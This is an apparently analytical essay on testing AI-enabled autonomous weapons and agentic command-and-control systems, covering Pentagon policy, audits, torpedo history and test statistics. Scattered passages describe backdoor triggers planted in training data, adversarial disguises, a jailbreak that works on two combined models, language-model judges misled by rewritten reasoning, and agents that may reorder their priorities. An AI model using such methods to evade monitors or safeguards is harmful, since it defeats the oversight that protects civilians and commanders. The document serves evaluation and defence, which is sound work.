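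Human Rights Watch has long criticised the directive for allowing such waivers and argues that a department's own policy cannot replace binding law. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, complained more broadly that the 2023 revision seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. But Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one, and that the new text supplied "the mechanics". Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called most of the changes relatively minor.

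Klare and Scharre may be describing the same effect, since a review that programme managers know how to request will also be easier to pass. Scharre's point about the procedure is persuasive, because a review that nobody knows how to begin protects no one, but it does not answer the objection to the waiver. The deputy secretary is most likely to grant one during a war, when commanders most want a new weapon and have the least time to examine it. Outsiders cannot check how often this has happened. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

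### Pressure to move faster

Memorandum 11 also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS. Annual review is sensible because the technology changes fast, though a weapon that takes two years to develop could pass its first review under one set of rules and face its second under another. The memorandum reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden years, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It still requires testing for security and reliability, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*.

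Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether a "compressed" 90-day deadline left enough time for analysis. He also raised the danger that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident on an ally's territory, in the hope that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Ordinary accident statistics would not reveal this danger.

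The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a board that can waive testing requirements not written into statute, and set a target of adopting new AI models within 30 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the strategy as seeking to prioritise speed. The board cannot waive Congress's requirement that major weapon programmes undergo operational testing before full production. But the directive is department policy, so the board could waive its testing requirements, and the statute may not cover a munition cheap enough to be a small programme. The 30-day target mostly concerns general-purpose models for staff work, but a month is very little time to find out whether a new model in a targeting tool makes different mistakes from the one it replaces.

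Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defends this approach. In a January speech quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm done by AI that does not behave quite as intended. He has a point about delay, since troops may die if they have to wait another year for a weapon that works under jamming. But he cannot know which risk is greater without an estimate of how often the weapon goes wrong, and testing is the main way to get one before a war.

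The Pentagon has also reduced suppliers' ability to restrict how it uses their AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a new policy requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March. Suppliers often know more than anyone else about how their models fail, though they are poor substitutes for independent testers because they have products to sell.

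The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He described much of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run operational tests through their own agencies, but the cut left about half as many people to set the standards and check the services' work while the number of AI systems was growing.

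New organisations may take over part of the testing. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to help build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" rapidly. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate authorities he already has if Congress does not pass legislation for the command.

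National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the office preparing the command will design a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding, and lists a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 would go further by creating a similar command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. In October, only the Senate's version included the provision, and it was uncertain whether the final act would.

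Testers who work close to operators see problems sooner, and a munition that waits a year for a place on a test range may face different jammers by then. But a commander whose job is to field large numbers of drones quickly would also supervise the testers whose findings could delay them. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the command to send every test report, with the raw data, to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation before fielding.

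### What the auditors found

In its report of 14 October 2026, GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined what programme offices do in practice. KJZZ describes a survey of ten officials involved in building ten weapons and tools, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes ten Pentagon components reporting on ten selected uses of AI. These uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The questions concerned the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which cover areas such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A 2021 memo set out the tenets, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they are not formal rules.

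Most of the ten officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Six reported that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Those six teams may have been more careful, because any AI system carries some risk in combat and the other four may not have looked for it. Some projects were at an early stage, when a missing monitoring plan matters less.

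Ten projects are too few to support a percentage for the whole department, which had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026. If GAO had chosen the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent, or roughly 25 to 245 of the 378. The selection was not random, so even that range may be wrong. The officials were describing their own work and had a reason to present it favourably, so their unfavourable answers are more believable. The survey does show that some projects have no known monitoring plan, and finding three in a sample of ten suggests that they are not isolated exceptions.

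GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 efforts in its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway by April 2026. The division that oversees the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a clearer role, but had done neither by 22 October.

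These gaps matter for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that strategy. The officials who approve the munition would have to confirm that it follows a strategy the department had not finished carrying out. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. His view fits the munition, since a recogniser that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles both endangers civilians and wastes warheads.

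### Rules outside the United States

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence. It relies on risk assessments and named people accountable for them, and does not set one error rate for every system. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report from the officers responsible for this work, describes efforts to put governance, risk management and training in place for different uses of AI. Naming an accountable officer gives that officer a personal reason to ask for better evidence, but two careful officers could disagree about how much evidence to require for the same munition.

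NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Its principle of reliability closely resembles the American one. Both require AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. Neither specifies an amount of testing, but a defined use helps testers design the trials. "Attack armoured vehicles" is too vague to test properly, because nobody could say which roads, seasons or kinds of traffic the trials should include. If the use is instead "attack armoured vehicles in this evacuated valley in winter", testers know which conditions to recreate.

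The legal review of new weapons has a firmer basis in treaty law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the directive requires a legal review anyway, including for modified weapons. The law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, so the lawyers need to know how often the munition confuses civilian and military vehicles. They might approve it for a front that civilians have left but not for a town.

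Article 36 does not specify how many tests the lawyers must see or require a state to publish its conclusions. If the engineers have tested only on empty ranges, the lawyers will have no error rate for mixed traffic and should either limit their approval to empty areas or ask for more trials. They may have little time to ask, since a recent American memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, calls for legal reviews generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information.

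A new international instrument could set common requirements. Government experts will work on one after November's UN conference in Geneva and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The conference decides by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a rule.

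The draft rules were weakened before the conference. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian negotiators secured the removal of requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a person verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. The Red Cross still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Restoring the deleted words would require governments to produce some evidence of reliability, but each would still decide for itself how often a reliable weapon may fail.

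## Designing tests that say something about war

No rule specifies how often a reliable weapon may fail, so testers have to agree with the fielding authority on what they are trying to show before they plan any trials. A common way to do this is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into three parts. The claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why the observed behaviour should carry over to the field.

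The argument linking the test results to the claim is the easiest part to leave out, because a file with a clear claim and hundreds of test reports looks complete without it. But it is usually the weakest part when the weapon has never been in combat.

### An assurance case for the munition

Suppose the developers of a loitering munition claim that it attacks only armoured vehicles. As evidence, they offer 400 summer flights over a desert range, in which it attacked dozens of tanks and none of the parked lorries. No number of flights over that range could support so broad a claim, because they would not show how the recogniser classifies other vehicles in other conditions, such as a snowplough in winter.

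A claim limited to stated operating conditions is easier to support than a general one. The developers might claim that when a system running software version 4 loses its radio link over one evacuated valley, in daylight, between December and February, fewer than one search in a thousand ends in an attack on something other than an armoured vehicle. The fielding authority has to choose that limit, which determines how many trials the testers need. The developers must then address each way the valley might differ from the test conditions.

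| Possible difference | What the argument must establish | How testers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | The trials included the kinds of vehicle left in the valley, such as abandoned buses and tractors | Compare the trials with recent aerial video of the valley |
| Weather | The recogniser works as well over snow as over the test ground | Repeat the trials over snow |
| Navigation | The munition stays inside the valley under jamming | Jam satellite navigation as well as the radio |
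| Enemy action | Likely disguises and decoys do not cause wrong attacks | Have a separate team try to fool the recogniser |
| Software | Units load the same version that testers flew | Compare digital fingerprints of the two copies |

Navigation is easy to overlook. A jammer that cuts the radio link may also disrupt satellite navigation, so the munition may be most likely to stray from the valley just when it starts choosing targets by itself. No test of the munition can show that the valley is empty of civilians, so the assurance case has to name someone who checks this before each launch.

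Narrowing the claim makes the munition less useful, because units can't use it in March or in the next valley until testers have done more trials. It also lets developers cheat by searching the results for the conditions in which the munition did best and drawing the envelope around them. The fielding authority can prevent this by setting the envelope before testing begins, based on what the mission requires, and by demanding fresh trials for any envelope proposed later.

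### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, and the Navy took almost two years to find and fix its main faults. The Navy had designed the torpedo's Mark 6 exploder to sense the change in the magnetic field beneath a steel hull and set off the warhead under the keel, where one explosion could break a ship in two. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Frank Blazich describes early trials on 26 May 1926, when staff of the torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, fired two torpedoes with experimental exploders at an obsolete submarine. The first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the submarine in two.

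Those were the only two live tests of the exploder before the war, according to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, apparently because target ships and torpedoes were expensive. Both tests used an older torpedo, the Mark 10.

One success in two shots is consistent with almost any success rate, but the location of the tests was a more serious problem. The strength of the magnetic signal varied with latitude, so the exploder behaved differently in the Pacific. A hundred more shots off Newport would have given the Navy a good estimate of the success rate there, but a few in tropical waters might have revealed the fault.

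The torpedo also ran too deep. The Navy had tested it with inert warheads that floated it after its run so crews could recover it. Torpedoes with real explosives were heavier and ran deeper, according to an account from the University of Houston. By August 1942, tests under Admiral Charles Lockwood had confirmed that the Mark 14 ran 10 to 11 feet deeper than its setting, according to the Naval Submarine League.

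In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered crews to switch off the magnetic feature of their torpedoes. The torpedoes stopped exploding early, but many now hit ships without exploding. That July, the submarine Tinosa fired eleven duds in near-perfect conditions (Zimmerman, 2013). Lockwood's staff then fired live torpedoes at an undersea cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto a steel plate from a cherry picker. They found that a high-speed impact bent the rods that guided the firing pins. Lighter parts made the exploder reliable by October.

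These faults were hard to find partly because they hid one another. A captain whose torpedo passed harmlessly under a ship could not tell whether it had run too deep or its exploder had failed, and the Navy often blamed captains for the misses. The munition could have a similar problem. If its software fails to detect most vehicles, it will rarely attack a bus, even if it is bad at telling buses from tanks. Once the developers improve detection, mistaken attacks may rise sharply. Testers should therefore measure separately how often the software detects vehicles and how often it correctly classifies the ones it detects.

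The Submarine Review partly defends the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, pointing out that the bureau developed much better exploders during the war. This is fair, but those exploders did not help the crews who had to use the Mark 14 in 1942.

### Conditions the tests left out

The exploder's trouble in the Pacific resembles distribution shift, although the device did not learn from data. Recognisers that learn from data can handle some shifts much more easily than others.

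Testers can correct for a change in the mix of familiar vehicles if they have measured the error rate for each type. Suppose the recogniser mistakes one car in 1,000 and one tractor in 100 for an armoured vehicle. Where 95 percent of civilian vehicles are cars and the rest are tractors, it will make about 1.5 mistakes per 1,000 civilian vehicles. At harvest time, when half are tractors, it will make 5.5. A commander who had only the overall average from the tests could not have predicted this increase.

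No such correction is possible for things that never appeared in the tests. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study, warns that a model trained without data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in the cold. Inputs can also shift gradually as dirt builds up on a sensor, or change when the sensor's software is updated. Models cannot reliably detect that an input is unlike their training data. The munition might classify a snowplough as armoured with high confidence, so requiring high confidence before it attacks would offer little protection.

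Testers can get some idea of how a recogniser handles unfamiliar vehicles by leaving whole types, such as combine harvesters and fire engines, out of its training data and then counting how often it misidentifies them as tanks. A low count is encouraging, but the system may later encounter unfamiliar vehicles that look more like tanks than these do.

An enemy makes the problem harder by choosing the conditions. In trials, perhaps one tank in a hundred carries a disguise that fools the recogniser. If the enemy discovers that disguise, every tank may carry it within a month, and the average from the trials will no longer predict how well the recogniser performs. Small changes can be enough. The committee cites a well-known experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier read them as speed limit signs. An enemy can also learn a model's weaknesses by feeding it many inputs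 and studying the outputs. Engineers who recovered an unexploded munition, for example, could show its camera different paint schemes until they found one that fooled it.

In a backdoor attack, an enemy plants examples in the training data so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a marking on a turret. The committee judged it "intractable" to test for every possible trigger. It recommended protecting the data and adding monitors to detect a drop in performance during use. Testers can stage a backdoor attack to check whether the monitors detect it. Monitoring would be more useful for a surveillance drone that flies every day than for a single-use munition.

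The committee also wanted testers to work closely with red teams, which play the attacker. A red team should report how long it worked and what access it had. If five people with a copy of the software find three effective disguises in a week, a hostile army will probably find them too. If they find none, the fielding authority has learned only that five people couldn't find one in a week.

### Simulation, test range or exercise

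Testers can try the munition in several settings, which differ widely in cost and realism.

| Setting | Main cost | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Building it, since each run is cheap | Rare combinations of vehicle, angle and weather | Anything its programmers left out |
| Captive flight | Flying hours | How the recogniser classifies real traffic | The dive and the explosion |
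| Live firing on a range | A munition for every shot, and often a target | Whether the complete weapon works | Civilian traffic and inventive enemies |
| Exercise | Many troops and vehicles for days | How ordinary crews use it under jamming and confusion | Real strikes, and errors too rare to turn up in a few days |

In a captive flight, another aircraft carries the munition's camera and software, and testers record what it would have attacked. The aircraft could pass over a busy road for a week and collect thousands of views of buses without endangering anyone. But the Mark 14's practice warheads illustrate the risk of relying on captive flights alone. A camera bolted under a larger aircraft will vibrate differently from one in a small munition diving at full weight.

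The Department of the Air Force (DAF) has limited flying time for tests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies just over 1,900 test missions a year for all its programmes. A simulation could run that many munition searches overnight. Programmes will therefore be tempted to do most of their testing in simulation, which is reasonable only if the simulation is accurate enough.

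Testers validate a simulation by comparing its predictions with real trials. They choose conditions across the operating envelope, including its edges, write down what the simulation predicts for each, and then fly the munition in those conditions. The programmers must not have used these flights to adjust the simulation, since a simulation adjusted to fit a set of flights will usually match them.

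A simulation can match the average error rate of real flights and still be wrong about each type of vehicle. For example, it might predict two wrong classifications in 100 passes over tractors and eight in 100 passes over lorries, while real flights produce eight for tractors and two for lorries. Both give an overall error rate of 5 percent, but a commander who relied on the simulation would favour sending the munition to areas with tractors, where it actually makes more errors. Testers can also recreate real photographs in the simulation, with the same vehicle, angle and light, and check whether the recogniser gives both versions similar scores.

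A close match between simulated and real results supports the simulation only for conditions like those compared. Simulated snow, for example, remains unproven until someone has flown over real snow. A simulated enemy is even harder to validate, because nobody can observe tactics that the enemy has not yet invented.

A recogniser trained on images from the same simulation that testers use may learn quirks of the computer graphics, such as unusually clean edges on a tank's turret, and score well on the tests because of them. Testers can guard against this by using real images or an independent simulation.

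### Proposals for better testing

A National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and keeping it working. The Air Force would finish developmental testing, move on to operational testing and then clear the system for use. The committee thought this sequence failed for AI because deployed models were certain to meet conditions that were missing from their training data. It wanted aircraft to record their sensor data so that engineers could retrain and retest the models. It also wanted the Air Force to invest in synthetic data and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular systems. It knew of no commercial product that could support this work for scattered units with poor communications. The Pentagon has since issued a manual on testing AI, so these findings are partly out of date.

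*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that contracts require companies to disclose how they designed a system, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI" in it. It also recommended that operators work with developers early, when changes are cheap, and that testers help choose the measures of performance. The study suggested revising safety rules for tests, because losing an uncrewed aircraft does not kill a crew. Revised rules could allow riskier trials, although a munition with a live warhead still needs strict limits.

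The study also called for common, validated simulation tools across the Pentagon. Shared tools would save money and spare small programmes from building poor simulations of their own. But if many programmes tested with the same tool, one unnoticed flaw could distort all their results, so they would still need some independent checks.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose an AI readiness scale. The Pentagon already rates technologies from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operations. Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, object that an AI system could reach level 7 with a prototype in an operational setting and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They would add five criteria:

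- alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour matches commanders' intentions and rules
- justified confidence, based on test results
- governance, including version control, monitoring and clear responsibility
- data readiness, meaning that the training and test data fit the mission
- human readiness, meaning that operators know how to use the system and where it fails

They give the example of a loitering munition that must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. They also point out that a drone's recogniser trained only on summer images would have low data readiness for winter. Whether a weapon can respect such limits, and whether its training data match the conditions it will face, are good questions to ask about any weapon, and a conventional readiness level might not prompt them.

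The scale has no pass marks. One suggested milestone is "X% of operators qualified on the system", with no value given for X. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that judgments about alignment and human readiness are partly subjective, and they would sometimes allow a system to be used when it only partly meets one criterion. They argue that existing tools make the scheme feasible but do not try it on a real system, so nobody knows whether two assessors would give the same weapon the same rating. For now, the scale is more useful as a checklist for people writing an assurance case than as a measurement.

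### Agentic systems in command and control

An agentic system chooses many of its own steps, sources and tools, which makes it much harder to predict its behaviour in the field from test results. Richard and colleagues studied this problem for command and control, the work of directing military forces. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them.

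| Assumption behind ordinary tests | Why an agentic system weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two similar actions can have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | New tools and agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
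| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory can change its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent may reorder its priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass one another text that nobody specified in advance |
| A person can supervise the system | Its speed and opacity make it hard to step in |

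A programme could meet every testing requirement and still have little idea how its system will behave in a war. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with invented scenarios, two of which are especially useful to testers.

In one example, an agent tracks the readiness of units and recommends how to reassign them. One of its proposals moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A standard test plan would put both in the class "reassign a unit" and try one example. If testers picked the maintenance unit, they would miss the error that could lose the battle. They could define finer classes, but the combinations of units, tasks and times soon become too many to list.

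The testers could support a narrower claim. They might limit the agent to reassigning support units, or the programmers could add a rule that blocks any order to remove a screening unit within six hours of an attack unless the commander has authorised it. Testers could then run thousands of proposed orders through that rule and check that it blocks every forbidden one. The rule would still depend on the data, so if a clerk had listed the screening unit as a reserve, the order would go through.

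In the other scenario, a planning agent divides its work among three subordinate agents, which handle supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sensible plan, but the three plans assume different timelines or positions for the same forces. Supplies might arrive on Thursday for a strike planned for Tuesday. A tester who examined each plan separately would pass all three. The agents' outputs also vary, so two headquarters that give the system the same problem may receive different plans.

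Testers should run the whole system many times from the same starting point to learn how much its plans normally vary. They need this baseline to tell whether an update has changed its behaviour. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers can also plant a known error, such as a wrong weight limit for a bridge, and trace how far it spreads before something catches it. A separate program could compare the dates and positions in the three plans.

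Testing the agents together matters for security too. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues describe, an attacker got unsafe output from a combination of two models 43 percent of the time, but from either model alone less than 3 percent of the time. The experiment did not involve a military planning system, but it is a good reason not to infer that a group of agents is safe because each agent tested safe alone.

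In all, Richard and colleagues set out ten claims that testers might be able to support:

- **Defining acceptable behaviour:** the agent has a limited mission, testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even if the final answer looks fine, and software checks dangerous actions against explicit rules.
- **Keeping track of change:** testers can distinguish a real change from normal variation, trace its cause, and correct bad information in time wherever it has spread.
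- **Testing groups of agents:** testers can measure how the group differs from its parts, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their source, and detect new abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

These claims are modest, but some of the methods behind them are still immature. For instance, testers could save a great deal of labour by having a language model judge long records of an agent's steps. But Richard and colleagues report that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, can raise such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They consider these judges better suited to picking out records for people to examine than to certifying a system.

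The study has important limits, most of which its authors state. They relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They mostly inferred the weaknesses from how agents and tests work, and did not try the tests on a military agent. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints or from other industries. The authors chose their dozen interviewees through personal relationships and did not assess how to test human supervision. Their case against broad claims is still convincing, because a tester can see without an experiment how an ordinary test plan would miss the screening unit. It is not known whether the narrower claims would hold up in a real headquarters.

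### Language models on military tasks

Many of these agents would run on general-purpose language models, and researchers have begun to test such models on military work. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the planning stage in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief. The researchers checked the briefs against 1,257 requirements that planning experts had written for ten such crises.

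The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, counting both the requirements it met and the mistakes it avoided. The researchers also calculated a weighted score that gives a perfect brief 1 and deducts more for serious errors. Muse Spark scored 0.574, compared with 0.540 for Grok 4.6, 0.514 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.505 for GLM-5.3. With only ten scenarios, these gaps are too small to rank the models reliably.

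The pattern of errors is more informative than the ranking. The models met 58 percent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when they had to infer a judgment that no document contained. Six in ten failures were omissions, and a busy officer could easily approve a brief with omissions because nothing on the page would look wrong. The models were particularly poor at identifying what information a commander would still need, meeting only 31 percent of those requirements. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the serious mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, but still averaged 3.1 per brief.

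One model failed in a way that ordinary accuracy tests might miss. A content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, without any message. This happened to every brief it wrote for one crisis and to four of five for another. A headquarters that depended on the model would need to discover this before a war.

The benchmark includes no briefs by human officers, so it cannot show whether a tired staff would score above or below 62 percent. Another language model did the grading, and it agreed with the majority of an expert panel slightly better than the experts agreed with one another, though the experts agreed only moderately. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, in which Meta bought a large stake in 2025, so the first-place result for Meta's Muse Spark calls for some caution. But a judge model from a second company produced nearly the same ranking.

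*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Small models designed to run on equipment in the field broke the laws of war in nearly 70 percent of cases, while the leading closed models did far better. The scenarios deliberately posed legal dilemmas, such as human shields or protected buildings near military targets, so the figure is not an error rate for everyday use. It is still a serious warning, because a unit whose communications are jammed can't rely on a large model in a distant data centre. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios or compressed the models to fit smaller computers. A test of the full-size model is therefore poor evidence of how a compressed copy will perform in a vehicle.

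Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced the violations. But Li and colleagues' most rigorous check for memorised history requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so they ran it only on open models. Some closed models may have recognised the old battles.

Knowledge of military rules is easier to test than judgment. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, and reported "critical gaps". Extra training can improve such knowledge. *SALUTE* (2026) describes a model adapted for defence that beat two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, on all eight tasks in its benchmark. One question asked why satellite navigation makes it less urgent for artillery units to survey their positions on the ground. The same team adapted the model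 and created the benchmark. Answering questions about doctrine is also very different from planning an operation when some reports are missing and others contradict each other.

Officials may also come across a single "hallucination rate", the share of answers in which a language model makes something up. Browne and Bailey mention a rate of 10 percent for "some models" and 0.1 percent in tests where the model could look up documents before answering. They don't name the models or describe the questions, so neither figure can be applied to a model now in use. A headquarters that wants a rate for its own model will have to measure it with the kinds of documents and questions its staff handle.

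## How many trials support how strong a claim

To support the claim, from test results alone, that fewer than one in a thousand of the hypothetical munition's autonomous searches ends in a wrong attack, testers would need to run 2,995 searches without a wrong attack. This would be a zero-failure test, a test of fixed size that a system passes only if it never fails.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the munition has the same probability p of making a wrong attack in every search, and that the searches are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds in the next. The probability of a clean search is 1 − p, and the probability of n clean searches in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were 14 percent, 20 searches would all be clean only about 5 percent of the time. Testers who observe 20 clean searches can therefore reject error rates above 14 percent with 95 percent confidence. To find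 the limit for any other number of trials, they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Clean searches | 95 percent upper limit on the error rate | Wrong strikes in 1,000 searches at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 percent | 139 |
| 59 | 5 percent | 50 |
| 299 | 1 percent | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent | 1 |

These figures are limits, not estimates. After 299 clean searches, the true error rate could be 1 percent, or 10 wrong strikes in 1,000 searches, but it could also be far lower. Reporting the error rate as either 1 percent or zero would be wrong.

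The 95 percent describes how demanding the test is. A munition with a true error rate of exactly 1 percent would pass a 299-search test about one time in 20. This is very different from a 95 percent probability that the munition's error rate is below 1 percent, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. To calculate that probability, testers would also need to judge, before the test, how good the munition was likely to be.

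A zero-failure test can also reject a good design. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) plan tests by weighing the consumer's risk, that a bad product passes, against the producer's risk, that a good one fails. Suppose the munition's true error rate is 0.1 percent, ten times better than a required 1 percent. It would still fail a 299-search test about a quarter of the time. If testers allow one error, they need 473 searches for the same protection against a bad munition, but the good one fails only about 8 percent of the time. They have to choose the rule before they start, because extending a 299-search test to 473 after an error would raise the chance that a munition with a 1 percent error rate passes from 5 to nearly 8 percent.

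A munition that never attacked anything would pass every such test, so testers must also report how many tanks it attacks. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) make a similar check on software that estimates shop customers' ages. They raise the software's age threshold until it lets no under-18 in the test set through, then count how many adults it still accepts without a manual check. In one simulation with 600 under-18s, the threshold had to be almost 27 years, and the software accepted 71 percent of adults. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test could make the software look more reliable than it would if the threshold were fixed beforehand. The munition's developers should therefore count only trials run after they have fixed the threshold for classifying a vehicle as armoured.

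### Trials that resemble one another

Thirty searches over one road on the same afternoon will cover many of the same vehicles in the same light. If the recogniser handles the first search correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly, so the 30 results provide less information than 30 from different places.

Suppose testers fly 300 searches, 30 at each of 10 sites, and results from the same site have a correlation of 0.2. A correlation of 0 would make them independent, and 1 would make every result at a site identical. Survey statisticians handle such clusters by dividing the number of trials by a "design effect":

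design effect = 1 + (trials per site − 1) × correlation = 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8

The 300 searches then count as about 44, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 6.6 percent. More searches at the same sites would hardly help, because even a million searches at those 10 sites would count as fewer than 50. If testers instead flew five searches at each of 60 sites, the 300 would count as about 167 and the limit would be 1.8 percent.

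The correction is approximate, especially when errors are rare. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no errors, because every result is the same. They could estimate it from earlier trials in which the recogniser made errors, or report the limit for several plausible correlations.

Software errors often come in runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the extreme case, a system whose every result repeats the one before. Such a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 99.99 percent chance of passing a test of any length, because the first result determines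 all the others.

Real trials are unlikely to be that bad, but tests that are too easy, or scoring that misses failures, can have a similar effect. Scoring the munition is a practical problem because someone has to establish what it would have hit in each search. If the scorers notice only half of the wrong attacks, 299 searches with no recorded wrong attacks support a limit of 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

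### Conditions nobody tested

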